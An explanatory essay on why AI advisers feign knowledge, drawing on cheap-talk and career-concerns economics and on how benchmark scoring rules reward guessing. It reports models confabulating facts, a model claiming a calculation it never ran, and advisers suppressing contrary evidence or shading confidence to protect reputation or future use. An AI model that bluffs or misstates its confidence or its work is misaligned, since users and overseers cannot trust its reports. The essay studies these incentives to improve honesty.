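# Reputation and Feigned Knowledge in AI Advisers

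## What reputation means for an AI adviser

An AI adviser is a language model, or a software agent built on one, that gives people answers or recommendations. Its evaluator is whoever or whatever judges it: a user, a grader during training, a benchmark (a standard test with a published score) or a market. When evaluators reward an adviser for seeming well informed, it may do better by pretending to know than by admitting doubt. It may also stay silent to avoid being caught in a mistake. Economists studied this problem for decades in human experts such as stock analysts, managers and consultants, and researchers now apply the same theory to language models.

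In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model could have hedged, by marking the date as a guess, or abstained, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Any model can abstain, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of the same work, rejects the idea that hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) are inevitable.

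The three dates are feigned knowledge, meaning answers that an adviser gives as known when its own information does not support them. Feigned knowledge does not require intent to deceive. It can look identical to an honest mistake if you see only one answer. But if the model's training text had repeatedly given 3 July, the model would probably have answered 3 July every time, wrongly but with support. Repeating the question is therefore a rough test for feigned knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word "confabulation" for answers that lack sufficient knowledge and are therefore arbitrary or inconsistent across samples. The test misses some cases, such as a model that answers 1 January whenever it has no date.

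Researchers have also looked for the difference inside a model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the company's model Claude that is on by default and makes it reply that it lacks information. A competing signal for familiar names switches that circuit off, so Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer them about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Sometimes the signal fires for a name Claude has met but has no facts about, and it makes up an answer. This is close to honest error, since the fault lies in the model's own indicator of what it knows. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. This is harder to excuse, but their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the missing trace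 is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Feigning knowledge is not quite lying either. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, elicits a model's belief with a neutral prompt, then applies pressure with a second prompt. It counts a statement that contradicts the belief as dishonest and a false belief as inaccurate. This method requires the model to hold a belief, and in the birthday example the model seems to have had none to contradict.

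Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove correct, measured over many answers. An adviser that states 90 per cent confidence in a set of answers but gets only 70 per cent of them right is poorly calibrated, though it may not mean to mislead. An adviser overclaims when it states more confidence than its information supports, which can happen even when its internal probabilities are well calibrated. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 100 trivia questions in flat assertions. Its internal probabilities match its accuracy, but users who trust the assertions are wrong 30 per cent of the time because the wording doesn't express the model's uncertainty.

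### Private information, cheap talk and equilibrium

The theory needs an adviser who knows something the evaluator does not, and an evaluator who draws conclusions from what the adviser says. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models the adviser as an expert who receives a private signal about the state of the world, such as whether a stock will rise. The expert's ability determines how informative the signal is. The expert sends a message, and the evaluator later sees what happened and revises their belief about the expert's ability. The expert cares only about this belief, which is their reputation for ability.

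Bayes' rule governs the revision. A small example, with the structure of Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, and made-up numbers, shows why admitting ignorance is costly. Half of all advisers are competent. Competent advisers know the answer to 60 per cent of questions, and the remaining questions have no answer that anyone could give. Incompetent advisers know nothing. Before hearing anything, the user puts the chance that this adviser is competent at 50 per cent. That starting belief is the prior. If all advisers are honest, an incompetent one always says "I don't know" and a competent one says it 40 per cent of the time, so on hearing those words the user calculates:

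P(competent | "I don't know") = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

The adviser's standing has dropped from 50 to 29 per cent, even though a competent adviser may not have been able to answer the question either. A definite answer would have raised it to 100 per cent, because if advisers are honest, only competent ones give definite answers. If the user never learns the truth, any adviser without an answer gains by inventing one.

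Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium in this example. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone and the beliefs fit the strategies. Everybody answering every question can be an equilibrium, as long as saying "I don't know" would not improve the user's opinion of an adviser. The user then learns nothing about competence from hearing an answer, and the user's estimate stays at 50 per cent. That estimate is accurate for the average adviser, but the user is still worse off than with honest advisers. On yes-or-no questions with even odds, advisers know the answer to 30 per cent and guess the rest, so 65 per cent of their answers are right and the user cannot tell which ones. Honest advisers would have answered only 30 per cent of the questions, all of them correctly.

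Backus and Little distinguish two things the user might learn after getting advice. With state validation, the user learns the true answer and compares it with the advice. With difficulty validation, the user learns whether a competent adviser could have answered the question at all. A birthday is easy to look up, but it usually takes another expert to check whether the data a consultant received could have settled the client's question.

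Messages of this kind are cheap talk, meaning that the adviser's only reason to choose one over another is how the listener will react. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that cheap talk fits language models better than theories in which the sender commits to a reporting policy in advance, since a model usually replies after seeing the input and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders can verify. That work concerns partisan advice, the classic case of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), where the adviser wants the listener to take a different action from the one the listener prefers. Even a modest conflict of interest then severely limits what the adviser can convey. On a scale from 0 to 1, an adviser whose ideal action lies 0.12 above the listener's can at best convey whether the truth is below or above 0.26. In reputational cheap talk, by contrast, the adviser has no stake in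 the listener's action and wants only to be thought well informed.

### Career concerns

The idea that people act partly to influence what others conclude about their ability goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, considers a manager whose contract contains no bonus for results. The employer sets each period's wage by the output it expects, based on its assessment of the manager's ability. Today's performance therefore affects tomorrow's wage through an implicit contract, which gives the manager a reason to take unobserved actions that improve today's performance. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the paper without qualitatively changing its results.

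Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm, depending on how closely the returns to the manager's reputation align with the returns to the firm. The same condition applies to advisers. Working harder to look able still produces something, but an adviser who makes up a date to look able produces a wrong one. If the evaluator checks dates, the same concern for reputation encourages the adviser to find the right one.

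Reputation for honesty is a separate belief that the adviser reports what it knows without distortion. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish their model from older models of reputation for preferences, in which the listener wonders whose side the adviser is on. An AI adviser faces doubts about both its ability and its honesty. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who is unsure of both, and one observation can move the two beliefs in opposite directions. If dishonest agents always report high confidence, an agent that reports low confidence shows that it is honest. But it also reveals that it faces a task it will probably fail, which happens more often to less able agents. Whether the admission helps the agent depends on which doubt matters more to the user, so predicting what an adviser will do requires specifying which kind of reputation is meant.

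### Where an AI's reputation acts

Grades are the most direct channel. In training, a single response is graded against an answer key, or by another model or a paid worker. A good grade leads to an adjustment that makes similar responses more likely. In preference training, the developer trains a model towards the responses that human or AI raters prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, mentions "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. The leading case in Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) is a human judge who sees two conflicting chatbot answers and must pick the one that seems better informed. The choice can determine the training reward or which system the developer deploys.

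On leaderboards the evaluator judges a whole model, and developers then decide which version to release and customers decide which to buy. If the test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, guessing raises the score, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A model's rank also depends on the measure. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on an earlier release, puts Claude Fable 5 first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which weighs factual recall against invention, and first on recall alone, but 15th on how often a model answers wrongly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance.

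Users also rate the answers they receive. They can judge whether an answer was clear, agreeable and confidently worded, but they mostly lack an answer key and often can't tell whether it was true. Developers can feed the ratings back into preference training, and a dissatisfied user can leave for a competitor.

An agent that repeatedly does tasks for the same user is the closest analogue to Holmström's manager. Arghal and colleagues use the example of a software engineer who receives a series of feature requests. For each one, the agent reports its confidence, and the engineer then either delegates the task to the agent or does it personally. Delegating costs less but may fail. The agent earns its fee, and the engineer sees how well it performs, only if the engineer delegates. An agent whose objective is revenue or continued use therefore has to weigh its immediate fee against the engineer's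 future trust. Arghal and colleagues note that tuning on human feedback can push an agent in the same direction, even if nobody deliberately designs such an objective.

The developer behind all of these has a career in the ordinary sense. Customers, regulators and investors judge the company, and their judgment affects its sales and therefore what it trains its next model to do. Its reputation depends on more than seeming capable. Anthropic reports in its card for the 5.1 models that the new model is less honest under pressure than recent predecessors. A firm that cared only about looking capable would have little reason to publish that, although disclosure rules may partly explain it.

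### Does a model have a career to protect?

Career concerns may not apply to a language model, which earns no wage, does not fear dismissal and will not remember the conversation. They require an adviser who looks ahead, and it is far from clear that a model does so when it answers a question about a birthday.

Selection during training can produce the same behaviour as a motive. Suppose a model gives definite answers to hard questions 10 per cent of the time and hedges otherwise, and that raters prefer the definite answer in 60 per cent of comparisons. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the definite style by 60/40, its share passes 85 per cent after ten rounds. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on the model wanting anything. Hörner and Onuchic take the same view of their two chatbots, which are neither adversarial nor intentionally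 deceptive but are rewarded for seeming to have access to the facts. The same process would favour abstention if raters checked answers and marked down bluffs.

The reply is limited because equilibrium theory assumes an adviser that finds its best strategy, and selection finds it only if the training data are varied enough and the rewards consistent enough. Some evidence also suggests that training makes models aim directly to satisfy their grader, in which case they do have something like a motive. In practice, an adviser that looks ahead may change its answers as soon as someone tells it that errors now carry a penalty, while one whose habits come from selection may need retraining.

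The analogy with a human career is still weak in other ways. A consultant who is caught bluffing remembers it at the next meeting. A model talks to many people in separate conversations, and if it has no memory across them, one user's discovery of a bluff changes nothing for the next user unless the developer learns of it. Discipline by reputation requires the adviser to remember being caught, but in this case only the user does.

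Companies also replace models quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and the card for their successors came out twelve weeks later, on September 1. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A user who had spent the summer learning how far to trust the older model to abstain when it didn't know would have had to learn this again for the new one, but probably wouldn't have realized it because the name had barely changed.

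### Questions to ask of any adviser

These weaknesses do not remove the incentives, but they do mean that the word "reputation" settles little until one knows who is judging and what they can see. For a given adviser, the questions run in this order:

1. How do graders score it, and does a guess earn more than an abstention?
2. What will listeners infer about its ability from a confident answer, a surprising one or an "I don't know"?
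3. Could the cost of a visible mistake be so high that it withholds things it does know?
4. What can the evaluator check afterwards: the true answer, the difficulty of the question, or neither?
5. Do human experts under the same incentives behave as the theory predicts?
6. How do its actual users react when it expresses doubt, and do they reward accuracy about uncertainty or only confidence?
7. What has training on ratings and on correct answers done to the confidence it states?
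8. If users can hire it again, does it report differently when its own future use is at stake, and how would a test reveal that?
9. Which change in the rewards would make an honest statement of uncertainty its best reply?

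## Does the grading rule make guessing pay?

The simplest evaluator applies a fixed scoring rule. It compares each answer with a key and awards points, without inferring anything about the adviser's ability. Reputation plays no part yet, so whether to guess depends only on the expected points.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the adviser's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

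p − (1 − p) × L

points. That beats the 0 points for abstaining whenever

p > L / (1 + L).

Plain accuracy grading deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so L is 0 and the threshold for answering is also 0. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Deducting 1 point for a wrong answer raises the threshold to 50 per cent, deducting 3 points raises it to 75 per cent, and deducting 9 points raises it to 90 per cent. Credit for abstaining also raises the threshold. If wrong answers lose no points but "I don't know" earns half a point, the adviser should again answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure.

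Suppose an adviser knows 60 of the answers on a 100-question test, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25 per cent chance of being right. Under plain accuracy grading, it scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and averages 70 if it guesses. If each wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages 40, because about 30 of the guesses are wrong, while abstaining still earns 60. The two strategies average the same score when the penalty is a third of a point. If two advisers with the same knowledge took the test and only one guessed, anyone who saw only their accuracy scores would think the guesser knew more.

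### Where the guesses come from

Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain hallucination, but their account starts earlier, with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Nothing in that text marks a statement as true or false. They show that a model would produce errors even if every statement in the text were true.

The proof relates how often a model writes errors to how often it misclassifies statements. Half the statements to be classified are valid ones from the training text, and half are random errors. A statement is classified as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain cut-off. The model's error rate in writing is then at least twice its misclassification rate, minus two corrections. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The second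 is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated at the cut-off, which ordinary pretraining tends to ensure.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

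Later training could still teach the model to abstain on birthdays it has barely seen, but plain accuracy grading discourages this. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Web search makes errors rarer but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and a guess can then still earn credit.

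They also looked at how ten widely used benchmarks are scored. Nine mark each task right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that is partly made up. In four of the ten, a language model grades the answers and may occasionally accept a bluff, which makes guessing slightly more rewarding than the formula implies.

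An accuracy score can hide a large difference in error rates. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 per cent of the questions, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The older model is two percentage points more accurate but makes nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and an abstention none, deducting 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead.

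The models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. The newer model also isn't very cautious. Fewer than half of the answers it gave were right, and if each error lost a point, it would score −4, lower than the 0 it would get by always answering "I don't know."

### Printing the penalty in the question

Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted points for wrong answers, and candidates knew the rule beforehand. Kalai and colleagues want the same for language models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence, and would state the penalty for errors that makes following the instruction the best policy. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points (their preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3). In the revised version, which *Nature* published in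 April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, this became a proposal for open rubrics, meaning scoring rules that the test-taker sees before answering.

A hidden penalty would also punish guessing, but no single model can be best when the penalty is hidden. In the example of 100 questions, the winner under plain accuracy answers everything and the winner under a one-point penalty answers only 60, so a developer has to choose which rule to build for. A model that is told the rule can do well under both. Stating the rule also lets an examiner put the same questions at several thresholds and check that, at 90 per cent, at least nine in ten of the answers given are right. Kalai and colleagues would add stated thresholds to established tests such as SWE-bench, because they expect a few separate hallucination tests to have little effect while the main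 ones still reward guessing.

The instruction can be simple. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts that offer 11 frontier models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus 100 for an error, and ask them to maximise their expected reward. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when a model's confidence is above 99 per cent. *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes to the code for the *Nature* version, describes a run in which four frontier models are asked all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining.

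Open rubrics work only if models act on them, and so far models have followed them loosely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews the experiments. In one, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but their choices did not maximise their scores. They chose better when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In another, GPT-4o was told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10 per cent, but it abstained on 47 per cent of items. That looks far too cautious, unless its confidence really was 10 per cent or lower on almost half of them.

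The RiskEval experiment is the most informative of those under review. The models' abstention rate hardly changed as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. But scores improved when the researchers afterwards applied the right abstention threshold to the models' stated confidence. The models therefore had some usable information about their own accuracy but did not use it when deciding whether to answer.

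I-CALM found models far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Some of this difference is rational, because the reward has a larger effect on how confident a model must be to justify answering. Starting from a loss of 1 point for an error and no credit for abstaining, adding a tenth of a point of credit raises that threshold from 50 to 55 per cent, while adding a tenth of a point to the penalty raises it only to about 52. Test designers who want more abstention may therefore get further by increasing the credit than by increasing the penalty.

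Training doesn't automatically fix the problem either, and a single model that suits every threshold remains a goal. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also reports work in which one model, trained with the penalty stated in its prompt, responded only weakly to that penalty, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well at high penalties.

### When only first place counts

So far we have assumed that the adviser wants the highest average score. A developer on a leaderboard may care mostly about coming first, because the top place brings publicity and customers. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies this motive among economic forecasters. Suppose the consensus expects growth of 2 per cent and a forecaster has equally reliable private information that points to 4. The honest forecast is 3. But if only the most accurate forecaster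 wins a prize, a forecast further from the consensus has the advantage of fewer rivals close by to share the win if it proves right. The forecaster therefore announces a number above 3, giving the private information more weight than it deserves.

On a test, the same motive makes guessing attractive even when errors are penalized. Suppose each correct answer earns 1 point, each error loses 1, a rival has scored 61, and the adviser knows 60 answers. Abstaining on everything else guarantees second place. Guessing on two more questions, with a 25 per cent chance of getting each right, loses a point on average, but one time in 16 both guesses are right and the adviser finishes first with 62. A larger penalty would not deter an adviser who cares only about winning, because finishing third or last is no worse to them than finishing second.

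*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) studies an employer who wants to hire only good forecasters. The candidate receives information over time and may distort each forecast to look skilled. Among evaluation rules that involve no randomness, the best is to judge the candidate on a single prediction, made at a well-chosen moment, and ignore the rest of the record. This result does not carry over directly to benchmarks, because their questions are not successive forecasts of one event. But it suggests that more data does not always make a ranking fairer, since candidates adapt to whatever the evaluator uses.

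A long test protects against simple gambling. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that takes points off for errors. A model that guessed on 1,000 of them, with a 25 per cent chance of being right each time, would lose 500 points on average, with a standard deviation of only about 27 points, so luck could not make up the loss. Luck could make up the loss on a test of a few dozen questions. Developers can also enter several settings of one model and advertise whichever scores highest, which rewards variation between entries even if no single entry gambles.

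### How models score when errors cost points

AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is now the most prominent test of this kind. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1 and answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50 per cent. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the rise in scores understates the progress.

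The company also publishes accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. Any two of the three figures are enough to estimate how often a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or did not answer. The table gives these estimates for two of the leading models and adds the SimpleQA pair for comparison.

| Model and test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained or partial (%) | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 |
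|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 59 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model on the list. When it can't answer correctly, it still gives an answer more than two thirds of the time, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which is the better adviser depends on how much an error harms the user, and an error does more harm to someone checking drug doses than to someone brainstorming quiz questions. If a right answer earns 1 point, Claude scores higher when an error loses less than about half a point, and Gemini scores higher when it loses more.

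Declining to answer is also not enough to earn a high net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, but is not in the top three on net score, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In the spring figures, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent, but came only third on net score, with 20. It must have answered about 37 per cent of the questions wrongly and left only about 6 per cent without a full answer. A year after the launch of a test that penalises errors, frontier developers still make quite different choices about when a model should decline to answer.

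These scores probably don't come from memorising the test. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine evaluations behind the company's headline index. That gives it more weight than the separate hallucination tests of 2025 had, but less than Kalai and colleagues asked for. Another of the nine, FrontierCode 2.0, grades a software change on whether the software's maintainer would accept it, which gives an agent little reason to report that it could not find a solution. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, outside the nine, that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. That rule discourages adding invented material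 to good work, but it doesn't make submitting nothing better than bluffing, since both earn zero.

### What a penalty cannot do

A penalty helps only an adviser that can tell its good answers from its bad ones. In the earlier test of 100 questions, an adviser that could not separate the 60 answers it knows from its 40 guesses would give each answer the same 70 per cent chance of being right. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 70 per cent of its answers are right, but that calibration would be nearly useless here. It would answer every question and score 40 if the penalty for an error were 1 point, and answer none and score 0 if the penalty were 3 points. An adviser with the same knowledge that could tell the two groups apart would score 60 under either penalty.

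Kalai and colleagues argue that knowing one's limits can take less ability than knowing the answers. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. The example also suggests that this judgment may be hardest on subjects a model partly knows, which probably include most of a user's hard questions. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on questions chosen to lie beyond their knowledge. The models that declined to answer most often were not reliably the ones whose stated confidence matched their accuracy, although 14 models are too few to settle this.

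The weaker step in the argument is from published scores to training. A benchmark can influence a model only through developers, who may use its scores to choose which version to release or train on questions graded the same way. They don't have to do either. In their own training, developers can subtract points for errors or reward calibrated confidence, even while public leaderboards continue to count right answers. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

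The released models suggest that the connection between scoring rules and model behavior is loose. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was two points less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, which a company guided only by accuracy scores would not have done. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5.1, which abstains less than Mythos 5 and, as Anthropic reports, has a slightly lower net score. Yet a net score like the one on AA-Omniscience had been the key measure in the factual-knowledge tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card. Both companies presumably had other reasons, such as better performance elsewhere. So although a benchmark's scoring rule is reasonable evidence of which way developers feel pushed, it is poor evidence of what any particular model learned to do.

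## What an adviser says when listeners judge its ability

A fixed scoring rule gives the same credit for every right answer, but people judging an adviser consider how likely a competent adviser would have been to say the same thing, and they revise their opinion once they see how things turn out. An adviser that wants to look competent can anticipate this and adjust what it says. It may then hide good evidence, even from a listener who will later learn the truth.

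### The model step by step

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of reputational cheap talk, an adviser receives a signal about the answer to a question and sends a message to an evaluator. The evaluator then learns the true answer and revises its belief about the adviser's ability. The adviser's payoff depends only on that belief. Neither side knows the adviser's ability, and both start with the same prior about it and about the answer. The adviser can't prove what its signal was, so the evaluator needs a theory of how the adviser chooses what to say in order to interpret the message. In equilibrium, that theory is correct.

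The adviser doesn't know the true answer when it speaks. It therefore averages over the possible answers, weighting each by how likely its signal makes it:

expected reputation from message m = sum over answers x of P(x | signal) × (reputation after message m and answer x)

In the simplest version the question has two possible answers and the adviser's signal points to one of them. Ability t runs from 0 to 1, and the signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2, so an adviser with t = 0 might as well toss a coin and one with t = 1 is always right. Write E for expected ability and q for the prior probability of the likelier answer. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if

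(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2.

An adviser can report an unexpected signal without expecting its reputation to suffer only if the prior is no stronger than the signal. The upper limit on the prior is therefore the probability that the signal is right when the adviser's ability is unknown.

Suppose a factory manager asks an adviser whether a supplier will deliver on time. Half of all advisers have perfect signals and half have worthless ones, so E is 0.5 and the upper limit is 75 per cent. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment that used the same numbers. If the manager trusts the adviser to report its signal, being right gives the adviser a reputation of 2/3 and being wrong gives it a reputation of 0, because competent advisers are always right and the others are right half the time.

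Now the adviser's signal indicates a late delivery. If the prior for "on time" was 60 per cent, the signal raises the chance of a late delivery to 2/3. Saying "late" then gives the adviser an expected reputation of 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.44, and saying "on time" gives it 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.22, so it does better by reporting its signal honestly. If the prior was 80 per cent, the same signal raises the chance of a late delivery only to 3/7. Saying "late" then gives 0.29 and saying "on time" gives 0.38, so the adviser says "on time" despite its signal. With this prior, no equilibrium exists in which its advice is informative.

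Calling this a lie is a little harsh, since the adviser names the answer it now considers likelier, but the manager doesn't learn what the adviser's own signal was. The adviser could say, "I expect them to be on time, but my own information pointed the other way." A manager who believed this would know that the signal was "late" and would judge the adviser by that signal. The candid reply therefore scores 0.29, compared with 0.38 for a plain "on time".

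With one adviser and equal stakes, the lost evidence doesn't matter, because "on time" is still the better bet at 4/7. It does matter if a late delivery would stop the production line, because a manager might order from a second supplier at a 43 per cent risk of delay but not at 20 per cent. With two advisers, independent signals of a late delivery would together raise its probability to 69 per cent, but the manager doesn't learn of them because both advisers say "on time".

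Honest advice is possible only because the manager later checks the delivery. Without that check, a trusting manager who put the chance of on-time delivery at 80 per cent would raise an adviser's reputation from 50 to 62 per cent on hearing "on time" and lower it to 29 per cent on hearing "late". Competent advisers receive the expected signal more often than incompetent ones, so giving the expected answer makes an adviser seem competent. The adviser would always give that answer, even if the manager put the chance at only 60 per cent.

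A weaker prior allows honesty but doesn't guarantee it. At 60 per cent, the model also has an equilibrium in which the manager learns nothing from the adviser, and another in which an adviser with a contrary signal reports it four times in seven. In Meloso and colleagues' version, if the manager expects every adviser to say "on time", an adviser who says it keeps a reputation of 50 per cent whatever happens, while an honest "late" leaves it with 44 per cent on average. Trust is partly self-fulfilling, because honesty is better for the adviser's reputation only if the manager thinks advisers report contrary signals more than four times in seven.

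Conformity doesn't help the adviser once evaluators understand what it is doing. In the example, an honest adviser is right three times in four, so its reputation averages 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5, which is where it started. A conforming adviser's reputation also stays at 0.5. But Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the temptation to distort can still explain people's behavior when the evaluator isn't fully rational. A grader that always takes answers at face value is one such evaluator, and a conforming adviser could gain from it indefinitely.

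### Copying the adviser who spoke first

This line of work began with Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), which showed that managers may ignore their own information and copy others' investments to protect their reputations. In their account, this happens only if good managers' mistakes are correlated. If two managers agree and both fail, they share the blame, because the market can attribute the failure to an event that even good managers would have missed. If they disagree, the market suspects that one or both are incompetent.

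Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that advisers can copy one another even when their mistakes aren't correlated. In the factory example, with a prior of 60 per cent and two advisers whose signals are independent, the first adviser reports honestly and says "on time", which raises the probability of a punctual delivery to 82 per cent. That is above the limit of 75 per cent, so the second adviser says "on time" whatever its own signal. Scharfstein and Stein had missed this because they fixed the prior at the one value where an adviser learns nothing about its own ability from its signal. When the signals are symmetric, as they are here, that value is 50 per cent. In a long line of advisers, copying eventually begins for any prior.

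People also copy earlier decisions when those decisions contain more evidence than their own signal, which is sensible even if nobody is judging them. In the yes-or-no model with symmetric stakes, this motive and the desire to look competent produce the same behavior. So if a language model changes its answer after seeing another model's, that alone doesn't show that it is trying to look competent. A better test would make one kind of mistake much more harmful than the other, because an adviser that cared about the user would then speak up on weaker evidence.

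Correlated mistakes still strengthen the incentive to copy. Language models trained on much the same text probably share some of their mistakes, so a user who wants a real second opinion should at least get the second model's answer before showing it the first one's.

### Why finely graded advice becomes coarse

Honesty is harder than yes-or-no signals make it look, because most evidence comes in degrees and an adviser can misreport it slightly. With a yes-or-no signal, the adviser can misreport only by giving the opposite answer, and a lie that large often hurts the adviser more than it helps.

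In the earlier example, the forecaster's private information points to growth of 4 per cent and the consensus is 2. The two are equally reliable, so the forecaster's best estimate is 3. If the evaluator expects to hear the private information itself, and will judge the forecaster by how close that information comes to actual growth, the forecaster will claim that it pointed to 3. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that this is the best misreport when beliefs are bell-shaped. An evaluator who takes the claim at face value averages it with the consensus and arrives at 2.5, which is too low. The prize for the most accurate forecast had the opposite effect, leading the same forecaster to announce a number above 3.

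A shrewder evaluator might learn to read "3" as a signal of 4, but the forecaster would then say "2.5" so that the evaluator infers 3. However the evaluator interprets forecasts, the forecaster wants it to infer a signal closer to the consensus than the real one, so no code that reveals every signal can last.

In the general proof, honesty can be an equilibrium only if the gain from slightly shading an honest message is exactly zero at every signal. That gain is a covariance, which is positive when changing the message shifts the evaluator's belief towards higher ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, with continuous signals, the gain stays at zero across even a short range of signals only by coincidence. Honesty fails for an "open and dense" set of priors and reputational preferences. This means that where honesty works, an arbitrarily small change to the prior or to the adviser's preferences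 can break it, and where honesty fails, it still fails after small changes.

Honesty does survive in a few special cases:

- The signal is either exactly right or pure noise. Any number other than the signal has practically no chance of being exactly right, so the adviser reports the signal.
- Nobody has any prior expectation. The proof uses points on a circle, all equally likely, so the adviser has no expected answer to lean towards.
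- The signal carries no information about ability, so the adviser's reputation isn't at stake.

A near miss on a reference number is no better than a wild guess, which suggests that the pull towards the expected answer is weaker for exact facts than for estimates such as a growth rate or a completion date. This weaker pull doesn't prevent invented reference numbers, because an adviser with an unreliable memory reports false memories as readily as correct ones.

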